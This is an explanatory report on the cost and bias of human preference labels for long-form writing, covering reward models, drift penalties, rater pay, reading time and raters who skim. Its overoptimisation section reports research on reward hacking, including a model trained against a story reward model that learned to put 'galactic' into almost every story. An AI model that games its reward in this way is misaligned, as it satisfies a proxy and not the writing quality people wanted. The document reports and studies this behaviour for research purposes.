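# Cost and bias in human preference labels for long-form writing

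## How a reader's choice becomes a training signal

A preference label records that a reader, or a crowd of readers, preferred one text to another written for the same prompt. Developers use such labels to train language models, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a second model, the reward model, to predict readers' choices, and then train the language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

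Developers train models on readers' choices because many writing tasks have no answer key. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests, but it can't check a ghost story in either way. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) point out in *LitBench* that two authors may answer one prompt with different and equally valid stories. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, and gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model. The reader's choice between the poems becomes the standard because there is no other. If she picked the weaker poem because she was tired, nothing in the data will show it. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, cite a 2025 estimate that 56.4% of language model use involves open-ended work such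 as stories, advice and brainstorming.

### From two stories to a score

Suppose a prompt asks for a story about a lighthouse keeper who receives a dead man's letter. A language model writes two versions, A and B. A rater, a person researchers pay or recruit to compare or score texts, reads both and picks A.

Some labelling screens let raters record how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the early work on Anthropic's Claude that had no tie, so raters had to favour one response. Before training, though, almost everyone reduces the answer to "chosen" and "rejected", so several minutes of reading produce a single bit and the rater's reasons are lost. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), this is a weakness of the whole approach because the label does not show which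 qualities decided the choice or how much each one counted, so a model must infer this from patterns across many similar pairs and may learn surface features that only correlate with the choices.

One bit about one pair of stories is no help with a third story. A reward model fills the gap. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score r, for any text. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons:

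P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns the gap between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a wider gap gives a probability further from 0.5. Adding 10 to every score changes none of the probabilities, because they depend only on the gap. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

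To fit the scores, training minimises a loss over all labelled pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a reader prefers A is 0.69. The rater chose A, so the loss is 0.37. If she had chosen B, the loss would have been 1.17, and the correction to the scores would have been more than twice as large. If ten raters compare the same two stories and seven pick A, the loss is smallest when the predicted probability is 0.7, which means a gap of about 0.85. A pair on which readers have strong but opposite tastes can therefore end up with the same gap as a pair that everyone finds hard to tell apart.

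Fein and colleagues applied this loss to fiction. They fitted a reward model to 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit writing forum, and it identified the preferred story in 78% of the test pairs. They then used it to rank 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, all written by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and asked 46 crowd workers to compare the highest-ranked story with the lowest-ranked. The workers chose the highest-ranked story 57% of the time and the lowest-ranked 41%, a small margin for opposite ends of a ranking of 64. Accuracy on pairs that resemble the training data is a poor guide to accuracy on new machine-written text, which is what a reward model has to score in practice.

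Some reward models, called generative reward models, give their verdict in text rather than as a bare number, often after written reasoning. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) describes one for stories that reached 68% alignment with human judgements of creativity. A model judge is simpler. It is a language model that someone asks to compare or score texts in place of a human rater, often with a rubric (a written list of criteria).

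### From a score to a writing model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reviewed the pipeline from the first years of RLHF. Developers trained a language model on good examples, collected comparisons of its outputs, fitted a reward model to those comparisons, and then ran reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the language model's outputs, and each update makes high-scoring text more likely.

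Left to itself, this would drive the writing model towards whatever text happens to score highest. Developers therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

average score − β × drift from the starting model

Drift here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Take the stories that the new model writes, ask of each how much likelier it is now than under the starting model, and average the logarithm of that ratio. The best possible solution then has an exact form:

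new probability of a story ∝ starting probability × exp(r / β)

Making a story more likely adds its score but incurs a penalty of β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its original one. At the optimum, shifting probability from one story to another can't improve the total, so score minus penalty must be equal for every story. Solving for the new probability gives the exponential.

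In words, β is the price of moving away from the starting model. A high β keeps the writing close to what it was. A low β lets small differences in score decide almost everything. Take two stories that were equally likely at the start, with A scoring 0.8 higher than B:

| β | Odds of A against B after training | A's share of the two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| 1 | 2.2 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 55 to 1 | 98% |
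| 0.1 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.97% |

At β = 1, the writing model produces A about as often as readers would choose it, but at lower values it produces almost only what a modest majority prefers. The formula also multiplies by a story's probability under the starting model, so a story that the starting model could never have written keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score.

Rafailov and colleagues justify the penalty as a way to keep the writing model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to preserve variety. Their own method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), rearranges the formula so that the ratio of a text's new probability to its starting probability implies a score. This lets one train the writing model directly on the labels, without a separate reward model, though the labels are still the only source of information about what readers like.

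### Overoptimisation

A reward model gives high scores to some stories because readers would enjoy them and to others by mistake, and training raises the probability of both. Training so far that these mistakes dominate the results is called overoptimisation, or reward hacking. It is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of texts, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to those labels and optimised against them. During optimisation, the smaller model's score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. When they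 generated n texts and kept the one with the highest score, the gain in gold score followed the curve d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the drift and a and b are constants. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b). In their setup, the drift penalty helped no more than stopping early would have, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) documents overoptimisation in methods like DPO as well.

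The gold standard in those experiments was itself a model, and the tasks were general instructions. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) studied fiction in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model against the LitBench reward model for 200 steps. The reward score kept rising, but the score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, an outside benchmark, peaked at 58.9 and finished at 54.8. By then almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt had asked for. The benchmark relies on a model judge, so the four-point drop is only an estimate of lost quality, but the repetition of "galactic" can be seen without one.

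Replacing the reward model with a rubric does not remove the problem. When Motwani and colleagues trained a story writer against a model judge with a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model did not steadily improve. Reward models can also become unreliable as the writing model's output moves away from the texts they were trained on, which Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) give in *POLARIS* as a reason for avoiding them.

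### Measuring agreement between raters

If the label is the only standard, it matters whether a second reader would have given the same one. The plain measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters choose the same text. Kappa corrects it for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters judge 100 pairs of stories in random order and each picks the first story half the time, they will agree on about 50 pairs by chance. If they actually agree on 80, kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters more when raters favour one option. If every comparison pairs a human story with a machine's, and both raters pick the human one 80% of the time, the chance agreement rate is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of only 0.375. Krippendorff's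 alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters, even if some skipped some texts.

Reported agreement rates are easier to judge once converted to kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Motwani and colleagues had three professional annotators each compare 500 pairs of stories, and all three agreed on 70.8% of them. The other pairs must have split two to one, so two annotators agreed about 80.5% of the time on average. The annotators chose the trained model's story in 70.5% of cases, which puts chance agreement at 58%. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.53, assuming that the unanimity figure refers to the overall verdict and that nobody recorded a tie. For comparison, the same researchers cite a kappa of about 0.6 among expert raters of creative writing in a 2023 study, and call it moderate. Kappa doesn't show why annotators disagree, since hurried reading and real differences in taste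 both lower it.

### What can be wrong with the labels

Labels can be a poor training signal for a writing model if there are too few of them, if they record something other than the reader's judgement of the text, or if they record the taste of only one group of readers.

A shortage of labels has a measurable effect. Gao and colleagues found that reward models fitted to fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for what happens beyond that point. The achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

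√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller sets the limit, so a developer with few labels should also allow little drift. The logarithm makes progress slow. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by only about 41%. The rule fitted their experiments well, but a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels there and the prompts were general ones, so nobody yet knows how well it describes human readers of fiction. One result is encouraging all the same. In one condition they added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the trend survived. Random mistakes wash out in a large enough collection, if anyone can afford to have that much fiction read.

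Collecting more preference labels reinforces any systematic error in them. Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *StoryAlign*, assembled about 100,000 pairs of stories for training a reward model. For some 6,000 pairs, they labeled the story with more readers on Douban, a Chinese website, as the preferred one. For another 30,000, they assumed that a human original is better than a language model's rewriting of it, and they checked this assumption on 20 samples. In neither case did a reader have to compare the two stories. The LitBench labels come from Reddit upvotes, and Fein and colleagues concede that it is unclear what besides quality influences an upvote. These labels carry some information about quality, since crowd workers in the same study agreed with them more often than chance. Clicks also contain systematic errors that more data would reinforce, and a reader can click before reading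 the story.

Raters can also label carefully and honestly and still be unrepresentative. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users skew male, educated and middle-aged, and that their dataset reflects the consensus of those groups. Fitting the scores doesn't correct for this, because the score r depends only on the prompt and the story, not on who is reading. If 70% of raters enjoy ornate prose and 30% cannot stand it, the fitted scores describe a single imaginary reader who mildly likes it. Recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't change this result.

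## What it costs to have long text read and compared

Any rater's time costs money, and long-form text takes minutes to hours to read, so raters spend most of their time reading. A rater can compare two short poems in about a minute, but she needs more than a working day to read two novels before she can compare them.

### The price of one label

The cost of one usable preference label is roughly

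cost = r × p × (W / s + d) / (1 − q) + F / N

Here r is the number of raters who read each pair, p is their hourly pay, W is the combined word count of the two texts, s is reading speed in words per hour, and d is the time in hours a rater takes to decide. A share q of the pairs yields no usable label, so the cost of each usable label includes part of the cost of those pairs. F is one-off spending on recruitment, training and software, which the developer divides among N usable labels.

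Reading speed is the part of the cost that a developer can do least to reduce. In *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019), Brysbaert combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute and fiction, which has shorter words, at 260. Most adults read fiction at between 200 and 320 words a minute, and people reading in a second language are slower. Much of this pace is set by the eyes, which take in seven or eight letters at each stop and make about four stops a second. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation that converts this to 280 words a minute. He also cites a 2016 review which concluded that people can't read faster than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding.

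Suppose three raters each earn $25 an hour and read at 240 words a minute, which is close to the average for non-fiction and a little slow for fiction. Each rater needs about 17 minutes to read two 2,000-word stories. If each then takes three minutes to decide which is better, the label requires 59 minutes of work in total and costs about $25. A set of 50,000 such labels costs $1.2 million and takes about 49,000 hours, or about 25 people working full time for a year.

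Two 90,000-word novels take each rater 12.5 hours. The three minutes of deciding hardly matter any more, and the label costs about $940. Faster or slower readers change these prices, though not their scale:

| Reading speed (words a minute) | Two 2,000-word stories | Two 90,000-word novels |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $29 | $1,130 |
| 240 | $25 | $940 |
| 260 | $23 | $870 |
| 320 | $19 | $710 |

The table leaves out discarded work. Xia and colleagues asked annotators to confirm, for 600 prompts, that a human-written story was better than three machine-written ones, and dropped the 91 prompts where the annotators were unsure. If a developer lost the same 15% of pairs, each story label it kept would cost $29, and the set of 50,000 would cost about $1.45 million. Training adds less to the cost if raters stay. Ten hours of paid training adds 2% to the cost of a rater who then works for 500 hours,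 but 20% if she leaves after 50.

These prices limit how large a collection can be. If the threshold of about 2,000 comparisons that Gao and colleagues found also held for fiction, a developer would spend about $49,000 on story labels, or $1.9 million on novel labels, before the reward model was much better than a coin toss. Gains beyond that point are slow and logarithmic, while labels cost about $25,000 for a thousand pairs of stories and $25 million for a million. At $25 a pair, labeling as many pairs as LitBench contains would cost about $1.1 million, which helps to explain why Fein and colleagues used Reddit votes instead.

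### How much information a label gives

For its money the developer gets at most one bit per label, and usually much less. Suppose that most careful readers would prefer one of two stories, and that nobody knows beforehand which one. A rater who always picks that story gives one bit. If she picks it with probability a, her label gives

1 + a log₂ a + (1 − a) log₂ (1 − a) bits

At a = 0.75 this comes to 0.19 bit. The loss is large because the wrong labels look exactly like the right ones, so every label has to count for less. At $25 an hour, one rater costs about $8 for a pair of stories and $310 for a pair of novels, which gives these prices per bit:

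| How often the rater is right | Bits per label | Cost of a bit from stories | Cost of a bit from novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | $8 | $310 |
| 90% | 0.53 | $15 | $590 |
| 75% | 0.19 | $43 | $1,660 |
| 60% | 0.03 | $280 | $10,800 |

A label from a careful rater who is right 90% of the time is worth nearly three times as much as a label from one who is right 75% of the time, so the careful rater would be worth hiring even at double the wage.

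The same arithmetic applies to how many raters should read each pair. If three raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 84% of the time and gives 0.37 bit of information. Recording whether the vote was unanimous raises that to 0.45 bit. If each rater had read a different pair instead, their three labels would have given a total of 0.57 bit for the same wages. On these assumptions, a developer who only wants training data does better with more pairs and fewer raters on each. Having several raters read the same pair is still necessary for measuring rater agreement, and for test sets in which every label has to be trustworthy.

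Raters can also provide more information per word read by ranking several texts at once. Someone who reads four 2,000-word stories for one prompt reads twice as much as for a pair, but can compare six pairs. The six choices are not independent, because a rater who prefers A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C. Four stories can be ranked in 24 orders, so a full ranking gives at most log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits. A single comparison gives at most 1 bit for half the reading, so a full ranking can give more than twice as much information per word.

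In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI saved time this way when they trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. Labelers took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it. They usually made three comparisons per passage, which cut the average from 4 minutes to 1.8. The method worked well because all three comparisons shared one passage and the summaries were short. Two stories written for the same prompt share no passage, so each additional story adds 2,000 words of reading. With novels, the rater's memory also becomes a problem, since she would finish the fourth almost 19 hours of reading after the first.

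A label can be useful for training even if it gives little information. Wu and colleagues estimated that a comparison gives less than one bit of information, while a summary that a labeler writes from scratch potentially gives thousands. Yet a smaller model they trained on 10,000 written summaries and about as many comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries. The comparisons also took only a third as long to collect. With half as much data, the two approaches performed about equally well. One likely reason is that most of the information in a written summary is about incidental word choices, while a comparison directly indicates which summary is better. Comparisons of long fiction may be similarly useful, but they take longer to collect.

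### What published projects paid for

Published budgets rarely cover a comparison of two whole books. For their final test, Wu and colleagues had people read entire books, summarize them and then score summaries by other labelers and models. Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *FABLES*, hired people to check machine-written summaries of novels for false claims. In Chang, Goyal and colleagues' *BooookScore* (2023), proofreaders marked confusing passages in such summaries. Chiang and Lee (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?*, paid English teachers to score short pieces of fiction. Only Xia and colleagues' annotators judged which of several stories was best, and for many sets they just had to confirm a choice.

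| Project | What each person read for the job | What they did | Reported time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | One whole book | Wrote a summary, then scored others | Over 12 hours to read, over 1 hour to write |
| Kim and colleagues | Five summaries of a novel they already knew | Checked each claim and quoted evidence | About 11 hours, $200 per book |
| Chang and colleagues | One summary, without the book | Marked confusing passages and wrote questions | About 30 minutes, $15 per summary |
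| Chiang and Lee | 200 pieces of under 150 words | Scored four qualities from 1 to 5 | At most 5 hours, $140 |
| Xia and colleagues | Sets of four stories | Ranked them or confirmed a choice | About $10,000 for the whole project, including its software |

The reading time Wu and colleagues report suggests $940 is too low for a pair of novels. At 240 words a minute, a 90,000-word novel takes a little over 6 hours, but their labelers needed more than 12 hours for one book. If their books were about as long as those in the training set, which averaged over 100,000 words, the labelers read at roughly 140 words a minute. They had to write a summary afterwards and may well have stopped to take notes or reread. A rater who must justify a choice between two novels might do the same, and at that pace the label would cost about $1,600.

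The final test covered 40 books, and two labelers read and summarized each one. This took more than 1,000 hours, or $26,000 at $25 an hour, before anyone could score the models' work.

Kim and colleagues considered it infeasible to pay people to read long books just to judge summaries of them. Instead, they found 14 people on the freelance site Upwork who had recently read new novels for pleasure, and chose the study's 26 books from those they listed. The $5,200 budget therefore covered checking 3,158 claims, at about $1.65 each, but not reading the books. The novels averaged 121,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 90,000 words. Paying for that reading at the study's rate of about $18 an hour would have raised the cost by more than half.

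This shortcut also makes second opinions hard to get, because the second annotator must already have read the same book. Kim and colleagues found a second annotator for only two of the 26 novels. Annotators agreed on 91% of the 115 claims that two people checked (kappa 0.62). The researchers estimated that each further annotation would cost $200 to $250 per book and take about 10 hours. The shortcut can't be used for preference labels on newly generated novels, because nobody has read them yet. It would also risk biasing preferences between published novels, because people who chose a book and finished it are more likely than others to have enjoyed it.

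Chang and colleagues saved more by not having raters read the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens. Four proofreaders saw only the summaries and judged whether they made sense on their own. Marking up two summaries of each of 100 books cost $3,000 and took 100 hours. The proofreaders then checked one another's marks and upheld 79.7% of them. Each mark cost about $2.50 to make and about 25 cents to check, whether a person or a model had made it. Checking is this cheap only when the checker has little to read. A second opinion on which of two novels is better costs as much as the first, because the second rater also has to read both novels.

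Budgets for very short texts are also a poor guide, because raters spend a larger share of their time answering questions than they do with long texts. The teachers whom Chiang and Lee hired earned at least $28 an hour and spent at most 90 seconds on each piece. Reading 150 words takes under 40 seconds, so if they used the full five hours, they spent more than half of it answering the four questions. Reading takes up 85% of the time in the example with 2,000-word stories, and over 99% with novels. A developer who applied the teachers' rate of 70 cents per text to full stories would budget $4.20 for a pair with three raters, about a sixth of what the reading and deciding cost. The researchers also cut every piece off at under 150 words, so no rating reflects how a story ended.

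Xia and colleagues spent $10,000, or about $8.80 for each of the 1,133 sets of four stories in the finished benchmark. Students and graduates in English did the work, and language models had already ranked many of the stories for them. Confirming a ranking took about 30% less time than making one from scratch, so the $8.80 is closer to the price of checking labels than of producing them.

### Splitting a book into parts

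Wu and colleagues could not afford to have labelers read a whole novel for every label, so they divided the work. A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, or about 450 words. The model summarised each passage, using its summaries of earlier passages as context. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group. They repeated this step, usually for two more rounds, until a single summary of the book remained.

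A label could come from any point in this tree. The labeler read the text that the model had to summarise at that point, either a passage or a string of lower-level summaries, and chose the better of two attempts. She judged them only against that text, so she didn't need to know the book.

Reading and summarising a whole book took over 13 hours. Writing a summary of one part, or making a set of three comparisons, generally took 10 to 15 minutes, less than a fiftieth of the time. The amount of reading fell even more, from over 100,000 words to about 450 at the lowest level of the tree. Time fell by less because the labeler still had to think and write, and because the inputs higher up the tree were longer than a single passage.

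Splitting books into parts saves time only if people label a sample of the parts. A typical book had about 220 parts, and labelling them all at ten minutes each would take nearly 37 hours, almost three times as long as reading and summarising the whole book. Every part poses the same kind of task, so the model can learn from a few parts of many different books. A model trained only on the first 10 to 13 passages of each book and the one summary that joins them did about as well on full books as a model trained on the whole tree. Wu and colleagues collected about 100,000 written summaries and comparisons this way. They estimate that the same hours would have produced whole-book summaries of at most 2,000 books.

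More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7, a score that human summaries sometimes received, but on average the model's summaries were significantly worse than human ones and often read like lists of events. Mistakes also accumulated from each level of the tree to the next. When the lower-level summaries were less coherent, labelers agreed less about the summaries built from them, so the labels were least reliable at the levels closest to a summary of the whole book.

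Splitting the text caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model had only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Wu and colleagues also expected trouble with mysteries, where the importance of an early detail becomes clear only at the end, and with feelings such as love or resentment that build through hints too small for any chapter summary to include.

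These problems would be worse for preference labels on fiction, where raters need to judge the whole book. A rater who compares two versions of chapter twelve without reading the first eleven can tell which has better sentences and livelier dialogue, but not whether a character's death follows from what came before or whether the chapter repeats a scene from chapter four. A novel could win most chapter comparisons and still be the worse book, for instance if every chapter raises an intriguing question that the ending never answers.

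Summaries of the earlier chapters would give the rater back some of the plot but not the pacing. In Wu and colleagues' system, each round of summarising made the text 5 to 10 times shorter. A slow chapter and a brisk one both become a few sentences, so the rater can no longer feel the difference in pace.

Another option is to give one rater consecutive parts of the same book. Labelers in the OpenAI project often worked through the opening passages in order, which saved time because they already knew what had happened. It also gave them context that the model lacked when it wrote the summaries. That context would help with preference labels, but the more of the book a rater reads, the closer the cost comes to that of reading all of it.

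### What raters earn

The $25 an hour in the examples is close to the going rate for writers in general. ZipRecruiter's *Ai Training Writer Jobs (NOW HIRING)* (2026) gives a US average of $24.29 an hour as of June 2026, with most workers earning between $18.51 and $27.88. Mindrift, a company that supplies training data, offers English writers up to $30 an hour and specialists more, according to its page *Remote freelance writing jobs*. The same page lists typical pay for senior freelance writers as $60 to $150 an hour. A senior writer would take a large pay cut at $30, so that rate will probably attract people who are early in their careers or short of other work. Moneywise quotes the writer Ruth Fowler, who took up AI training because she needed money for rent and food.

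Some companies are looking for more experienced people. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* reports that some advertise for journalists and editors, and describes the work as essentially editorial because it involves judging whether a text is clear, accurate, well structured and natural. In 2026, CBS News reported on Robin Palmer, a Hollywood screenwriter who spends 30 hours a week teaching chatbots creative writing through Mercor, a company that recruits specialists for AI training. She looks at structure, characterisation and clumsy transitions, much as she would with a student. If she spent those hours only comparing texts, at the reading speed in the examples, she could compare about 90 pairs of stories a week, or two pairs of novels.

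Her pay is not public. A version of the same report, WDEF's *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, gives $105 an hour as the average for the AI training jobs that Mercor fills. That average is a weak guide to what a novelist or an editor earns because it includes doctors and litigators, and Moneywise found a Mercor listing that offered physicians up to $250. Better figures are hard to find because, as WDEF notes, job postings usually don't name the AI developer and workers must sign non-disclosure agreements.

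With three raters and no discarded pairs, the price of a label at each rate would be:

| Hourly pay | Basis | Two 2,000-word stories | Two 90,000-word novels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $24.29 | Average in ZipRecruiter's estimate | $24 | $910 |
| $30 | Most that Mindrift offers English writers | $30 | $1,130 |
| $60 | Low end for senior freelance writers, per Mindrift | $59 | $2,260 |
| $105 | Mercor's average across all fields, per WDEF | $103 | $3,950 |

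These figures are the raters' earnings, and a developer who hires through a vendor also pays the vendor's fee. At $105 an hour, labels for 50,000 pairs of stories would cost about $5.2 million. An expert at that rate would be worth her wage only if each of her labels gave more than four times as much information, measured in bits, as one from a rater paid $25 an hour. If the lower-paid rater is right 75% of the time, the expert would have to be right about 97% of the time. Few judgements of fiction are likely to be that clear-cut, so the case for paying experts has to rest on their noticing things that other raters miss.

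The way a developer pays raters also affects the labels it gets. Chiang and Lee paid per batch of stories, Chang and colleagues per summary, and Kim and colleagues per book. A rater who receives a flat $8.20 for a pair of 2,000-word stories earns $25 an hour if she reads both at an ordinary pace, and nearly $100 an hour if she skims them and chooses in five minutes.

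## What raters judge by when they do not read closely

Raters who are paid a flat fee per comparison earn the most per hour by reading the least, and developers can't easily detect this. Comparisons between stories have no correct answer to check against, so a careless choice looks the same as a careful choice by someone with unusual taste.

The developer can check a rater by comparing her choices with another rater's, but that takes a lot of reading. Suppose that 75% of the time, a careful rater picks the story most careful readers would prefer. Two such raters agree on 62.5% of pairs if their mistakes are independent, while a careful rater and one who clicks at random agree on 50%. Both raters must judge about 64 of the same pairs before that gap is two standard errors wide and can be distinguished from sampling noise. With 2,000-word stories, the careful rater needs 21 hours to judge those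 pairs and earns about $525. Detecting a skimmer who guesses from the first page and is right 60% of the time would take nearly 180 pairs.

### How long raters spend reading

The best-known measurements of reading time date from 2020 to 2022 and come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for fixed fees. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) worked with an online community whose members take turns writing shared stories. Two versions of a system built on the language model GPT-2 continued these stories, and Mechanical Turk workers scored 100 continuations from each. The workers saw only as much of the earlier story as the model had received, at most 1,024 tokens (roughly 770 words). Each task paid 50 cents, on the assumption that it took two minutes.

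Akoury and colleagues concluded from the short median gap between submissions that most workers had not read the context. Mechanical Turk's timer recorded an average of ten minutes per task, which would have been ample, but it overstated the time workers spent. They accepted several tasks at once, waited a few minutes and then submitted them in quick succession, so the timer ran on all of them together.

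The relevance scores fit that conclusion, since raters must know a story to judge whether a passage suits it. The community's writers, who were in the middle of writing these stories, gave the two versions 2.55 and 2.47 out of 5 for relevance, while the Mechanical Turk workers gave them 3.32 and 3.27. The researchers then ran the task again without the context or the relevance question, leaving only questions the workers could answer from a few sentences. With less to read, the workers agreed more on fluency. Fleiss' kappa, a form of kappa for three or more raters, rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for one version and from 0.11 to 0.33 for the other.

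Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, measured the same gaps between submissions on much shorter texts. They paid 20 cents for four scores on a story of at most 150 words. Workers with a median time under 40 seconds supplied about 42% of the ratings overall, and between 20% and 72% in individual experiments. One worker spent 360 seconds per story according to the timer, but a median of 13 seconds according to the gaps, about a quarter of the time that the fastest of a group of English teachers needed. The fee works out to $55 an hour at 13 seconds a story and $12 an hour at a minute a story.

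Hurried ratings shifted the average scores as well as adding noise. In one experiment with human-written stories, dropping the fast workers raised the mean coherence score from 3.92 to 4.33. Teachers could tell human stories from GPT-2 stories, but workers who saw one story at a time gave both kinds similar scores. The workers could tell them apart only when they saw them side by side. Close reading was difficult too, since the teachers took longer over the GPT-2 stories than the human ones and agreed less about them.

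In *Re3*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2022) asked workers to "quickly read or skim" two stories of 2,000 to 2,500 words each and answer seven questions. They told workers to expect about five minutes of work for $1.50. Reading every word in that time would require a speed of 800 to 1,000 words a minute, close to the limit for understanding given by Brysbaert's source, and would leave no time for the questions. A worker who read at an ordinary pace would have earned about $4 an hour instead of $18. Yang and colleagues accepted noisy labels to get more stories compared. The labels were indeed noisy, with kappa ranging from −0.05 to 0.20 in the two main comparisons.

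Even so, the workers rated 60% of the new system's stories coherent, compared with 45.7% of those from a simpler system, a statistically significant difference. Individual answers were close to noise, but each comparison used 300 of them, enough for much of the noise to average out.

Better pay doesn't guarantee full reading either. *RankGen* (2022) avoided Mechanical Turk workers, citing Karpinska and colleagues. The project instead hired freelancers with experience in writing, teaching or editing, and budgeted $25 an hour. Its advertisement offered $100 for judging two sets of 200 fragments, which at that rate is no more than 72 seconds per comparison. The time estimate came from the average for earlier work, so people with relevant experience were also reading faster than most adults do, or skipping text.

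| Project | Text in each task | Reading time at 240 words a minute | Time taken or allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akoury and colleagues | Up to about 770 words | Just over 3 minutes | 2 minutes assumed in the fee |
| Karpinska and colleagues | Up to 150 words | 38 seconds | Median under 40 seconds for the workers behind 42% of ratings |
| Yang and colleagues | 4,000 to 5,000 words | 17 to 21 minutes | About 5 minutes |
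| *RankGen* | 340 to 450 words | 85 to 112 seconds | At most 72 seconds |

These figures are out of date. The machine-written stories came from GPT-2 and GPT-3, and companies such as Mindrift and Mercor now quote raters an hourly rate, which removes the direct reward for speed. But reading dozens of stories a week is still tedious, and hourly pay doesn't help if the developer has budgeted only enough time for raters to skim.

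### The cues that replace reading

A rater who hasn't read two stories still has to choose one, so she goes by what she can see quickly, and length is the easiest thing to see. Yang and colleagues generated two versions of 50 stories from the same outlines, one about 50% longer than the other. Workers called 64% of the longer versions interesting and 42% of the shorter ones, although they also marked slightly more writing problems in the longer ones. Part of this preference may be deserved, since the researchers noticed that stories that stopped early could seem cut off before their main events. But some workers may have seen only that a story was longer and assumed that more effort went into it.

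Headings, lists and bold type let a reader find the main points of an essay or answer without following every sentence. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, trained small language models to answer questions and follow instructions, using several different reward models. The untrained model used such formatting in 29% of its answers. Training against two of the reward models raised this to 67% and 81%, and annotators often remarked that the formatted answers were more readable. They ranked the model at 81% first among the small models but scored the model at 67% second from bottom, so formatting alone did not determine their judgments.

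The opening counts for more when the rater stops early. At 240 words a minute, a worker who spends the five minutes given in Re3's instructions on two stories reads about 600 words of each, a quarter to a third of it. In the premise of one Re3 story, a student named Shannon falls through a time portal into the 19th century. About 450 words in, Shannon's friend Hannah explains that Jaxon, the man Shannon was supposed to fall in love with, proposed to Hannah instead. Jaxon doesn't learn that Shannon comes from the future until about 1,300 words in, and from there the story follows its premise quite well. A worker who stopped at 600 words would reasonably have marked the story as not following its premise. The same worker would overrate a story that began well and then got worse.

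Fluency is another cue that raters can judge at a glance. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites a 2021 study by Clark and colleagues in which Mechanical Turk workers tended to judge a text more by its form than its content. Careful readers also notice the surface. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), by Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, people commenting on very short stories addressed spelling, grammar and coherence more often than language models did, while the models commented more on style and on material to add or cut. The comparison is a little unfair to the humans, because the researchers had deliberately damaged three-quarters of the stories, some of them in ways that produced bad grammar. Current language models rarely make grammatical mistakes, so fluency now does little to separate two machine-written stories, and a rater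 who skims has to rely on other cues.

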